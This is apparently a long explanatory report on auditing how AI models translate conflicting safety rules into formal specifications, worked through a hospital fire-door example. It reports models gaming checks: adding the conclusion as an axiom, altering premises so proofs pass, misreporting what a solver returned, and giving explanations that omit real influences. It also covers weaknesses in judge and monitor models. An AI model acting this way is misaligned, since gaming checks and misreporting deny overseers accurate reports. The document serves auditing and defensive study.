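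The user may not have a fixed weight for each priority. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that one person can hold several priorities with no settled way to trade them off. They also point out that choices between two individual cases can't reveal some priorities, such as proportionality, because these concern a whole pattern of decisions. A programme manager who can't say how many older mothers are worth one low-income mother may still be able to compare two complete call lists. Showing her simulated results from several candidate reward functions would probably be more useful than asking her for a number.

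### When one requirement is a safety limit

Averaging makes sense when more of one good thing can make up for less of another, but many safety requirements don't allow that. The position paper *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) gives "The robots should work together efficiently without collisions" as an example of an instruction that expresses more than any single number could. Most people would read "without collisions" as a limit. Suppose a model translates the instruction into 1 point for each delivery and −100 for each collision. A plan with 150 extra deliveries and one extra collision then scores 50 points more than the safer plan. Even with such a large penalty, more than 100 extra deliveries outweigh a collision, a trade-off nobody agreed to.

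The same problem arises when a model adds a safety reward to an existing reward for completing a task. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) adds rewards in this way to teach agents how people want a task done, and it counts safety requirements among the specifications that agents should respect. Whether safety comes before the task then depends on the relative size of the two rewards. The paper also proves that a reward based only on the current state and action can't express some specifications, such as a preferred order of subtasks. Adjusting the weights on the two rewards would not be enough to capture a requirement of that kind.

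None of the three welfare rules enforces a limit either. Under the sum, a gain elsewhere can offset a violation. The product excludes a candidate only if one of its scores is exactly zero. The minimum favours the candidate whose lowest score is highest, but if every candidate breaks the limit, it still selects one of them.

Xiong and Tambe treat preferences as something to maximize partly because strict constraints can conflict and leave no solution. This is reasonable for a call list, since an imperfect list is better than none. With safety requirements, however, the people responsible need to know when no solution exists. A safer design would first remove every candidate that breaks a limit in any simulated situation, then apply the welfare rule to the rest. If the hospital's fire and pharmacy rules were both limits, and the simulation included smoke with no pharmacist present, no candidate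 would remain. The fire officer and the head of pharmacy would then have to decide which rule takes priority.

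## Formal translations that pass their checks but change the premises

A formal translation can pass every automated check and still describe different rules from the ones people wrote. Four studies from 2026 examine how this happens and how to detect it, though none was designed to test conflicting safety requirements. A translation of a hospital's rules can change a premise in the same ways, but the error rates don't carry over, because the studies used logic problems, confidentiality agreements, Texas statutes and cloud-security settings.

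### Valid proofs from altered premises

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) examined whether a model that writes both a translation and a proof will distort the translation to make the proof work. They gave 303 short logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both since replaced by newer models. Each problem has premises in English and a conclusion that may be true, false or uncertain. The model translates the premises into axioms (statements accepted without proof) in the formal language Lean 4. Lean checks that the proof follows from the axioms, but it can't check that the axioms match the English.

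In the one-stage version, the model wrote the axioms and the proof together. In some runs, it chose which answer to prove. In others, the researchers told it to prove the conclusion true or report failure, and separately to prove it false or report failure. In some of these prompts, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. A model that freely changed the premises to fit the requested answer could have proved both answers.

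Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the one-stage outputs, depending on the model and condition. When the models chose their own answer and committed to true or false, they were right 94% to 98% of the time. When told to prove the wrong answer, they mostly reported failure. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged the translations behind 124 wrong answers and found 95 faithful. The hint raised the share of unfaithful translations from 12 of 75 to 17 of 49, a small sample. Kim and colleagues concluded that there was no systematic gaming, by which they mean translation errors that let a proof succeed where a faithful translation would not. But most of their checks start from a wrong or inconsistent answer, so they could easily miss a changed premise that led to the right answer.

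In the two-stage version, the model first wrote the axioms and left the proof blank. A second call received those axioms, with an instruction not to modify them, and filled in the proof. A program compared the two stages and found that GPT-5 had added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 attempts. Of the 105 additions the researchers classified, 59 stated the conclusion as an axiom. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed proof attempts, and the design may have encouraged this because the second call couldn't correct the translation.

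DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms between stages. Its errors were in the translation itself. In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. No premise says that Tokyo hosted those games. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning trace included the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The proof passed, the answer matched the dataset's, and the judge did not detect the change. The frequency of such errors is unknown because the count would have depended on the same judge.

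### Two ways to lose the door conflict

Suppose the hospital asks a model to prove that its two door rules are realizable. With *s* for smoke, *p* for a pharmacist opening the door and *k* for a locked door, the theorem is

for every *s* and *p*, there is a *k* such that (s → ¬k) and (¬p → k)

This is false because of the night with smoke and no pharmacist, but either of the failures above would produce a proof that Lean accepts:

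| Failure | Pharmacy rule after translation | Axiom added while proving | Visible when comparing stages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added axiom | ¬p → k | s → p | Yes |
| Altered premise | (¬p and ¬s) → k | None | No |

The added axiom means that a pharmacist is at the door whenever there is smoke. The theorem holds exactly when that is true, so the model has assumed what it had to prove, as GPT-5 most often did. The axiom leaves the rules unranked, and a solver would report a contradiction if someone asserted that there was smoke and no pharmacist. The altered premise ranks the rules by adding an exception to the pharmacy rule, so a solver would find no conflict in the same case.

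Seven of the logic problems had contradictory premises. In four of them, one premise says that James works in the lab and another says that he doesn't. When told to prove each answer in turn, both models proved both answers on seven problems, at least six of which must have been among the contradictory ones. A faithful translation of the contradiction would allow both proofs, but a model that left out whichever premise conflicted with the answer it was told to prove would have produced the same result. Kim and colleagues excluded these problems as errors in the dataset. That made sense for a study of gaming, but these were the only problems in which a model had to translate premises that could not all be true.

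### Assumptions that a contract leaves out

Logic problems usually state every premise they need, whereas contracts and safety rules rely on background knowledge. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, gave five models clauses from real confidentiality agreements and asked whether each clause supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. They first relabelled 400 examples from an existing dataset using a strict definition. If *P* is the clause and *H* the statement, then

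*H* follows if "*P* and ¬*H*" is unsatisfiable

*H* is contradicted if "*P* and *H*" is unsatisfiable

and every other case is neutral. This moved 89 examples from "supported" or "contradicted" to "neutral", mostly because they needed an assumption that the clause didn't state. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". It doesn't follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state the purpose.

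The researchers added variants of some examples, bringing the test to 610 examples. They compared two ways of asking for a direct answer with two that used a formal translation. In one of the translation methods, the model reported what the solver would return for its formulas. In the other, the researchers ran the solver Z3 on the formulas. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Direct, annotators' guidelines | Direct, formalization prompt | Model reports solver's answer | Z3 |
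|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models did best when they reasoned over their own formulas, but this holds for only three of the five models. Z3 scored lower partly because it returns "neutral" when an assumption is missing. Some models also wrote code that never ran properly, which counted as an error. Such code made up 28.7% of Llama's outputs but none of Claude's.

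The models often misreported what the solver would return, claiming that a statement was supported or contradicted when Z3 returned "neutral". The researchers call this "scope laundering" and found rates from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen (28.6% without invalid inputs). A hospital checking its rules for conflicts therefore needs the solver's own output rather than a model's report of it.

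Models also added assumptions to the formulas. One clause requires a party to return all materials on request. A model's translation included axioms about permissions and about duties that outlast the agreement, although the clause mentions neither. The prompt had asked for the usual assumptions of a contract, so the model was partly following instructions. *Know Your Limits* treats such additions as the central difficulty, because no clear boundary separates a valid inference from an unjustified assumption.

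An assumption of this kind could settle the door conflict while looking like background information. A model might write that the pharmacy rule applies during normal operation, then add that operation is normal only when there is no smoke. Each formula looks reasonable on its own, but together they have the same effect as an exception for smoke. The head of pharmacy would have to read both to notice the exception.

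Wang and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a "neutral" result, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. For the proof about the door rules, the solver would return s → p. Someone could then ask the head of pharmacy whether a pharmacist is always at the door when there is smoke, which she could answer without reading a formula. The system in the study would have handled a real conflict less well, because it counted the model's code as invalid if the premises contradicted each other, just as it did with code that wouldn't run.

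### Translating a rule there and back

Comparing two versions of a translation can reveal an error without a correct answer to check against. VeriMed does this by translating the same sentence several times. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, send each rule through a loop instead:

1. A model translates the rule into a formula.
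2. The model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
3. The model translates the new English into a second formula.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas differ. If there is none, they are equivalent and the rule passes.
5. If they differ, a judge model looks for the step that went wrong. It compares the original rule with the first formula, then that formula with the new English, then the new English with the second formula, and stops at the first mismatch.
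6. A model repairs that step, redoes any later ones, and the solver tests again, for up to three rounds.

The researchers tested the loop on 150 traffic rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 hunting and fishing rules from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. They compared their targeted repair with repairing a random step and with starting again from the original rule. These are the numbers of rules that passed:

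| Rules | Translating model | Judge | No repair | Random step | Start again | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude | 67 | 100 | 97 | 128 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT | 92 | 118 | 127 | 124 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude | – | – | – | 136 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude | 48 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT | 51 | 59 | 65 | 60 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude | – | – | – | 72 |

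Targeted repair worked best when Claude was the judge. GPT attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of traffic diagnoses and 97% of wildlife ones, mostly because it was prompted to check that translation first. When the researchers removed the fixed order, those rates fell to 9% and 16% in the cases they retested.

A formula can pass the test and still have the wrong meaning. A small language model separately compared each original rule with the English from step 2, and a rule counted as drifted if the model classed the two as unrelated or contradictory. After targeted repair, 9.4% to 24.2% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 13.6% to 45.5% of those that failed. Within each combination of code and model, failing rules drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones. Across all the repair methods, about 16% of passing results drifted, though the comparison model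 is easily misled by shared or missing words.

### How a preference survives the loop

Suppose a model reads both door rules and, in the first translation, adds the exception for smoke to the pharmacy rule. Translated back, the formula becomes "If there is no smoke and no pharmacist is opening the door, the medicine-store door shall be locked." That sentence is clear, so the second translation produces the same formula and the rule passes the equivalence check. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using the example of a first translation that silently drops part of a rule.

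The judge in step 5 could have caught the exception, because it starts by comparing the original rule with the first formula. But it runs only when the two formulas differ, so it never checks a rule that has passed, however badly the first translation changed the meaning. If the model had added the exception in the second translation instead, the solver would have found the difference.

The measure of drift might also miss the exception, because it counts only pairs of sentences that seem unrelated or contradictory. The original pharmacy rule implies the version with the exception, but not the reverse. Pairs with implication in only one direction made up nearly a third of the passing results, and none of them counted as drift. The researchers attribute many of these pairs to wordy back-translations of correct formulas, so their share doesn't show how often rules were altered, but an added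 exception would be hard to spot among them.

Exceptions in the statutes themselves caused the opposite problem, and were among the patterns the researchers found in the 26 rules that no method could repair. The back-translation turned an exception into a positive statement, and the next translation encoded the reverse of the original meaning. The loop could therefore reject a rule with a legitimate exception and pass one with an invented exception.

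Like VeriMed's repeated translations, the loop handled each rule by itself, so the model never saw rules that conflicted with the one it was translating. Amrollahi and colleagues say that to translate heavily cross-referenced rules faithfully, the model probably needs to see the connected rules together. Seeing them together would also give the model a reason to reconcile them. The researchers advise against using the output in safety-critical applications without independent review by a qualified expert, even when the output has passed the loop's checks.

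### Certificates that a formula is strong enough

A translation used for safety doesn't always have to match the rule exactly. *Safe Autoformalization* distinguishes two roles. A formula that someone enforces must be *sufficient*, meaning everything it permits satisfies the rule. A formula that someone relies on must be *necessary*, meaning it follows from the rule.

Take two versions of the pharmacy rule, and suppose the head of pharmacy means the strict one:

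Strict: ¬p → k

Lenient: (¬p and ¬s) → k

Only the strict version is sufficient, because the lenient one lets the controller open the store when there is smoke. The lenient version is necessary, because anyone relying on it assumes only that the store is locked when there is neither smoke nor a pharmacist, and that also holds under the strict rule.

To find out which formulas are sufficient, the method has a model write several candidates. A solver groups equivalent candidates and arranges the groups from stronger to weaker in an *entailment graph*. For each stronger formula *u* and weaker formula *v*, it also computes exactly what the weaker one additionally permits:

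*v* and ¬*u*

For the two pharmacy rules, this is

s and ¬p and ¬k

which is smoke, no pharmacist and an unlocked door. A second call to a model, known as the oracle, decides whether these extra cases still satisfy the English rule in its context. If they do, the search moves to the weaker formula. If they don't, it stays where it is. A search in the other direction finds the strongest necessary formulas. Any gap between the two results is itself a formula describing the situations that remain ambiguous, which gives people a precise question to answer.

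The selected formula is provably sufficient as long as the oracle never wrongly approves a case. If the oracle wrongly rejects some cases, the result is only stricter than necessary. Wrong rejections are therefore much less dangerous than wrong approvals, but the guarantee still depends on a language model's reading of the English.

They tested the method on 64 rules for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 of these, all the candidates were equivalent. On the other 20, an expert compared each selection with the behaviour of real deployments:

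| Method | Matched the reference | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest group of equivalent formulas | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Model picks the most consistent formula | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same oracle, one question per formula | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The graph itself helped, since the same oracle did much worse without it (last row). But the test had only 20 cases. Even if they were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. In a larger test of 152 statements, a model flagged suspicious selections, and a manual review of those found three in which the oracle had approved a formula that was too weak. Nobody inspected the unflagged selections.

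One of the cloud rules requires logging on all the methods (kinds of request) of a web interface. Three of the ten candidate translations required the interface to have at least one method and to have logging on every method. Four required logging only if any methods existed. This resembles an added exception, because it accepts an interface with no methods, which Amazon's services treat as a violation. A majority vote would have chosen this weaker version, but the entailment graph isolated the difference and the oracle rejected the weaker version.

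### When a certificate would miss an added exception

A certificate would expose an exception to the pharmacy rule if only some candidates included it and the oracle judged the extra cases by the pharmacy rule alone. The solver would isolate the case of a night with smoke, no pharmacist and an unlocked door. The oracle should reject that case because the rule makes no exception for smoke. Even if the oracle wrongly approved it, the case would be in the log for a person to find.

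In the published theory, if every candidate included the exception, a reliable oracle would reject them all and the system would report that it had no sufficient formula. However, the researchers' implementation skips this check and assumes that the strongest candidates are sufficient. In the test of 152 statements, ten sets of candidates contained no sufficient formula, and the researchers discovered this only by manual review. When all the candidates are equivalent, as they were for 44 of the 64 cloud rules, the implementation has no pair to ask the oracle about. If a model added the same exception to every candidate, the implementation would therefore accept the exception.

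The fire rule could also influence the oracle. If it is in the context, the oracle may interpret the pharmacy rule as never meant to apply in a fire and approve the exception. The guarantee then covers the oracle's interpretation, which may not be what the head of pharmacy meant. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the candidates and as the oracle, so the same learned preference could affect both.

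In principle, the method could report the conflict. Suppose the context states the fire rule and the fact that some fires will start with no pharmacist present. The strict pharmacy rule contradicts that context, so no controller could enforce it there. The published method excludes such formulas and reports that no sufficient formula exists, which would alert the hospital. The implementation omits this check too, so it could certify the strict rule as safe to enforce even though the controller can't obey both rules. That is still safer than an unreported exception, because both rules remain in the specification and a realizability check can find the conflict.

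## Auditing a set of rules for hidden priorities and reporting the result

Auditing rules for hidden priorities involves finding where they conflict, measuring which rule the model prioritizes, comparing any formal specification with the original sentences, and reporting the result. The example here combines published methods to illustrate these steps on the hospital's two door rules. The counts for the door controller are invented, and nobody appears to have run the whole sequence on real safety rules.

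### Finding the conflict

The easiest method is to give a model all the rules and ask which ones conflict. In *Translation Titans, Reasoning Challenges*, Fazelnia, Mirakhorli and Bagheri (2024) tried this with GPT-4 on 55 software requirements that contained 15 conflicting sets. GPT-4 found 5 of them. They then had GPT-4 translate the requirements into logical formulas, which the solver Z3 checked for conflicts. This combination, called SAT-LLM, found 12 of the 15 sets with no false positives.

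The solver helped most with conflicts among three or more rules, where the score rose from 1/4 to 4/4. In one example, an administrator must approve transactions, approval requires database access, and the administrator must not have that access. Any two of these rules are compatible, so comparing them in pairs would miss the conflict.

Fazelnia and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and newer models are probably better at answering the direct question, but SAT-LLM's misses are still instructive. It missed conflicts where one rule stops an operation under some condition and another forbids it altogether. To keep the translations consistent, the researchers had told GPT-4 to write "stop" as "not allow". But "not allowed when it rains" is logically compatible with "never allowed", which may be why the solver found no conflict.

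SAT-LLM checks whether all the formulas can hold together. The door rules pass because they can all hold on a night without smoke, so the auditor also has to assert the triggers to expose the conflict. Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a vendor's description of a feature in its coding tool, includes a check of this kind. A model encodes each rule as an if-then formula, and a solver determines whether all the rules can hold while one rule's trigger is active. In the vendor's example, the solver detects a conflict between a rule that puts an order on backorder when stock runs out and a rule that forbids backorders.

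Activating one trigger at a time isn't enough for the door:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| A and B and smoke | Satisfiable, with a pharmacist opening the door |
| A and B and no pharmacist | Satisfiable, with no smoke |
| A and B and smoke and no pharmacist | Unsatisfiable |

Kiro also describes a search for pairs of rules that can be triggered together but have conflicting requirements, which would find the door conflict. The page gives no detection rates, so a buyer would have to test the tool on rules with known conflicts. The vendor warns that a solver can report conflicts in situations that never occur, because people rarely write down what everyone in a field already knows. Someone at the hospital therefore has to confirm that a fire could start with no pharmacist present.

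A model can also settle a conflict before the solver runs. In another of Kiro's examples, one requirement is to "remove" a property record and another is to retain it for audit. The tool first has a model rewrite vague requirements, which the vendor says happens automatically behind the scenes. The rewritten version only hides the record from users, and this removes the contradiction before any logical check. That choice is sensible, but the model made it, so an audit should start from the sentences that the rule owners wrote.

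### Measuring the priority

The auditor now knows which situation to test, and runs the door controller in a simulation with smoke and no pharmacist. In half the runs the door starts locked and in half it starts unlocked, so that doing nothing doesn't always favour the same rule. The auditor also runs both orders of the rules. If A wins with probability *a* when it comes first and *b* when it comes second, then

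preference for A = (*a* + *b*) / 2 − 1/2

order effect = (*a* − *b*) / 2

The preference is how far A's average success rate is from 50%. A positive order effect means that a rule succeeds more often when it comes first.

Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.5. The preference and the order effect are then both 0.2. The fire rule wins 90% of the time when it comes first, but half of its 40-point lead over an even split comes from its position. The lead disappears if someone moves the pharmacy rule to the top. An auditor who tested only the current prompt, with the fire rule first, would miss this and might call the 90% a firm preference.

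With *n* independent runs in each order, both figures have the same standard error:

½ × √((*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) / *n*)

With 100 runs per order, the standard error is about 0.03, so the 95% interval for each figure is roughly 0.14 to 0.26. With 20 runs per order, the interval is 0.07 to 0.33, which is too wide to distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the order effect is zero and the preference is 0.5, its largest possible value. The output stays the same when the auditor swaps the order of the rules or runs the model again. An auditor who looks only for unstable output would therefore miss the hidden priority, even though the model decides against the pharmacy rule every time. To find it, the auditor has to compare the door's position with each rule.

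When A wins all *n* runs, the standard-error formula gives zero, which overstates the certainty. A Wilson interval still works at the extremes, and its 95% lower bound here is *n* / (*n* + 3.84). *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) reports a lower bound of 77% for 13 successes out of 13. For 100 out of 100 the bound is 96%, which is still consistent with the fire rule losing about once in 27 fires. Raising the bound to 99% takes about 380 runs in each order with no failures.

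A strong preference can also hide an order effect. If A wins 90% of the time when first and 50% when second, coming first multiplies its odds by nine. Suppose another model has the same ninefold effect but a preference a thousand times stronger. A then wins about 99.99% of the time when first and 99.9% when second, and 100 runs in each order would probably all come out the same. An experiment on whether order matters less for important rules should therefore compare odds, because percentages near 100% barely change even when the odds change ninefold.

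These intervals account for chance but not for the wording of the prompt, which changed the size of the position effect about fivefold in Fitch's experiment, so the auditor should repeat the test with several phrasings. Varying the wording matters even more if the model's settings make it repeat the same output, because 100 runs of the same prompt then provide no more information than one.

### Listing every smallest repair

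If the model has produced a formal specification, the auditor can have a solver list the possible repairs. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) defines a minimal correction set as a set of statements whose removal restores consistency, when removing only some of them would not. Each correction set must include at least one statement from every minimal conflict. In the paper's example, statement 4 is impossible by itself, and statements 1, 2 and 3 can't all hold together, so each minimal correction set consists of statement 4 and one of the other three.

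When there is smoke and no pharmacist, the only minimal conflict is between A and B, so the possible repairs are removing A or removing B. The auditor can also let the solver remove facts about the situation, such as "no pharmacist". That repair is a real option, because the medicine store could be staffed at all hours.

Suppose the hospital's insurer adds rule C, that the medicine store must always stay locked. A now conflicts with C as well as B. There are two ways to resolve the conflicts without removing a rule unnecessarily, which are to remove A alone or to remove both B and C. A program that minimizes the number of removed rules will always remove A, the fire rule, although nobody decided that it mattered less.

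The same thing happens when a program shows only one repair. *An Overview of Direct Diagnosis and Repair Techniques* (2021) describes algorithms that use a complete ranking of the requirements to find the preferred repair. This is useful if the rule owners chose the ranking, but if the ranking is just the order of the clauses in the file, the program has turned that order into a priority.

The auditor should therefore show the owners every smallest repair. A long document may have too many to list, since ten separate conflicts, each between two rules, give 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. Presenting the repairs for each conflict separately keeps the list short. The list identifies which rules have to change, and the owners can usually add an exception to a rule instead of deleting it.

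### Comparing the specification with the original rules

A specification that already contains an exception has no conflict left to repair. To find the exception, the auditor needs a formula for each original rule, translated without the other rules in the prompt and confirmed by the rule's owner. If F is the delivered specification, the solver then lists every state that satisfies

F and ¬A

and every state that satisfies

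F and ¬B

These are the states that the specification permits but an original rule forbids. The lists differ for each kind of change:

| What the model did | Permitted states that break A | Permitted states that break B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept both rules | None | None |
| Added an exception to B | None | Smoke, no pharmacist, unlocked |
| Added an exception to A | Smoke, no pharmacist, locked | None |
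| Omitted B | None | No pharmacist, unlocked, with or without smoke |
| Omitted A | Smoke, locked, with or without a pharmacist | None |

Weights need a different check, because a weighted rule doesn't forbid anything outright. The auditor can have the solver find the best-scoring door position in each situation. If A has the greater weight, the result is the same as if B had an exception, so the auditor also has to read the weights in the file. For a reward function, an external selector with a stated welfare rule at least puts part of the trade-off in writing.

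The comparison depends on accurate formulas for the original rules. A round-trip check can't confirm their accuracy, because it passes any invented exception that survives translation back into English. The rules' owners can check the formulas without reading logic by marking which situations their rules forbid. For example, smoke, a pharmacist's presence and the door lock give eight combinations, and the head of pharmacy can mark the ones her rule forbids. If she marks an unlocked door with no pharmacist as forbidden both with and without smoke, her rule has no exception for fires. With more variables, she could check a sample that includes every state in which two rules clash.

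### A sample disclosure record

The result should be short enough for the fire officer and the head of pharmacy to read. A completed record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conflicting rules | A: all doors unlock when a sensor detects smoke. B: the medicine store stays locked unless a pharmacist opens it. |
| Triggering state | Smoke, with no pharmacist at the medicine store |
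| Options | Unlock, which breaks B. Stay locked, which breaks A. Staff the store at all hours, which satisfies both. |
| Behaviour before the decision | Unlocked in 90 of 100 simulated runs with A first and 50 of 100 with B first |
| Chosen option | Unlock. B now has an exception for smoke. |
| Authorized by | The fire officer and the head of pharmacy, with names and date |
| Precaution | Dangerous drugs go into a safe inside the store |

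The authorization turns the model's priority into the hospital's. For each conflict, Kiro asks the user whether to keep the requirement as it is or change it, but the user can let a model answer instead. A record should show when a model answered, because its answer doesn't mean that anyone responsible for the rule has accepted the risk. If both door rules are kept unchanged, the controller will still have to follow one over the other during a fire, so keeping them isn't a neutral answer.

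If nobody has decided yet, the field should read "nobody". Until someone does, the owners can use the measured behaviour to see what the controller is likely to do.

### Asking first, reporting afterwards or stopping

Asking a person before the model translates a rule gives the rule's owners the most control. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for signal temporal logic, a language for rules about timing and measured values. If a requirement is vague, the system asks for the missing detail. If the requirement seems ambiguous, a model writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and uses the differences to write a question.

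When Fang and colleagues gave the ambiguity stage 50 clear requirements, each of the five models they tried asked at most two unnecessary questions. More clarification was needed on one benchmark of requirements, where the full system took an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement. When the researchers replaced the specialized question-writing with a generic prompt, the average rose to 6.5 rounds for the vagueness stage and 6.0 for the ambiguity stage, and the formulas became less accurate.

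A user's answer doesn't guarantee a correct formula. In the paper's main example, the user specifies that one signal must decrease by 0.5 over the 30 seconds after another signal first exceeds 0.2. The printed formula instead requires the signal to be below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the recording. This may only be a mistake in the example, but a hospital would still need to check the finished formula against its answer. ClarifySTL also handles only single sentences, so it would generate no question about two door rules that are each clear but conflict.

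During a fire, the controller should carry out the option the owners authorized and report it. If the conflict is new, stopping while the store is locked amounts to following the pharmacy rule, even though it may seem safest.

Stopping works better when the action can wait and can't be undone. Suppose one rule requires staff to destroy expired medicines and another requires them to keep anything under investigation. Waiting to destroy medicines covered by both rules would do little harm, but staff couldn't recover them once destroyed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions to AI agents, suggests that permission prompts should show how easily the user can recover from an action and ask for extra confirmation when recovery would be difficult.

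### Whether the model's stated reason is the real one

The sample record has no field for the model's explanation. An explanation can help the owners understand a choice, but models often leave out factors that influenced it.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, put hints into multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Twelve open-weight models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases. They acknowledged some kinds of hint less often, including those that relied on their tendency to agree with the user.

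Tafveez found a similar gap in decisions about safety. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to choose whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. For cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, Tafveez changed the prompt to present the evidence as a named report that might exist instead of scattered background records. This reversed 48% to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned the change. Conversely, when the stated probability of a problem rose to 70%, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Tafveez selected decisions that were likely to change, so these rates don't apply to decisions in general.

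An auditor can test for an unreported influence without trusting the model's explanation of its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives a model two versions of the same input that differ in one factor, then looks at the pairs in which the decision changed. If the factor had no effect, the changes should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, shows whether the imbalance is too large to be chance. The paper counts an influence as unreported if the model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the changed pairs.

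In one test, adding a sentence about an applicant's minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision changed. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

The same test works for the order of the door rules. Suppose the auditor runs 100 scenarios in both orders. In 45 of them, the fire rule wins only when it comes first, and in 5 it wins only when it comes second. If the model explains nearly all 50 of these changes by the importance of saving lives and never mentions order, its explanation is incomplete, and the auditor should add the order effect to the record.

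An auditor can also test a model's stated reason by changing the fact behind it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open-weight models which option they had ruled out and what information that option lacked. The study then added either that information or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and asked again. In one run, the missing information changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. Two other runs didn't confirm this difference. In the strongest result, an irrelevant sentence had more effect when attached to the option the model had named than when attached to one it hadn't mentioned.

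If the controller's stated reason for unlocking the store is that someone might be inside, the auditor could add a sensor reading that shows the store is empty. If the controller still unlocks it, the stated reason wasn't necessary for the decision. Another set of runs should add an irrelevant reading instead, to check that extra text alone doesn't change the decision.

Explanations may improve as models do. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at identifying changes to a text that would reverse their decisions, but it still advises against treating these explanations as direct access to a model's reasoning. For the duty desk, a record of what the door did and which rule it broke is more reliable than the model's explanation.

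### Warnings that people stop reading

People tend to stop reading frequent warnings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, and most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

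*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which AI agents mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompts didn't give them enough information. The prompts typically showed a command but not its effect on the files. Staff at a duty desk would have the same trouble with a message that gave only a door number and the word "unlock", but they would know what to do if it said "Medicine store open, no pharmacist present".

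An audit reduces the number of warnings by putting each conflict to the owners once, in advance. It also avoids many of the false alarms that He and colleagues found when they told models to look out for conflicts. Once the triggering state is known, an ordinary program can check whether there is smoke and no pharmacist present, read the position of the lock and send the message. The staff then get a warning only when the conflict occurs, and they get it even if the model writes nothing.

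### When the auditing model shares the bias

Several of these steps can use one model to check another, but both may make the same mistake. Tests by Fang and colleagues give a rough measure of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected about 60% to 63% of vague requirements overall, but 81% of those that GPT-4o had correctly found. The two models tended to find the same problems, so a second model adds less protection than its own score suggests. The tests covered problems in single sentences, so the overlap for conflicting safety rules could be higher or lower.

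The main danger in auditing for hidden priorities is that the controller and the auditing model have both learned to put escape from a fire first. An auditing model from another developer may help, but it could have learned the same preference from similar text.

The most important parts of the audit don't need a model's judgment. A solver can list the states, a program can read the lock in both orders, and the rule owners can decide which states they meant to allow. But a model has to translate the rules if people don't, so the owners should confirm the original formulas.

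If an auditor uses a model as a judge, people should check a sample of its labels. Tafveez had two people independently classify 90 of the explanations that models gave after seeing the safety evidence, and compared their labels with an automated judge's. The two people agreed with each other in 82% of cases. The judge agreed with one of them in 81% and with the other in 68%, so checking it against only one person could have made it seem much more or less reliable than it was.
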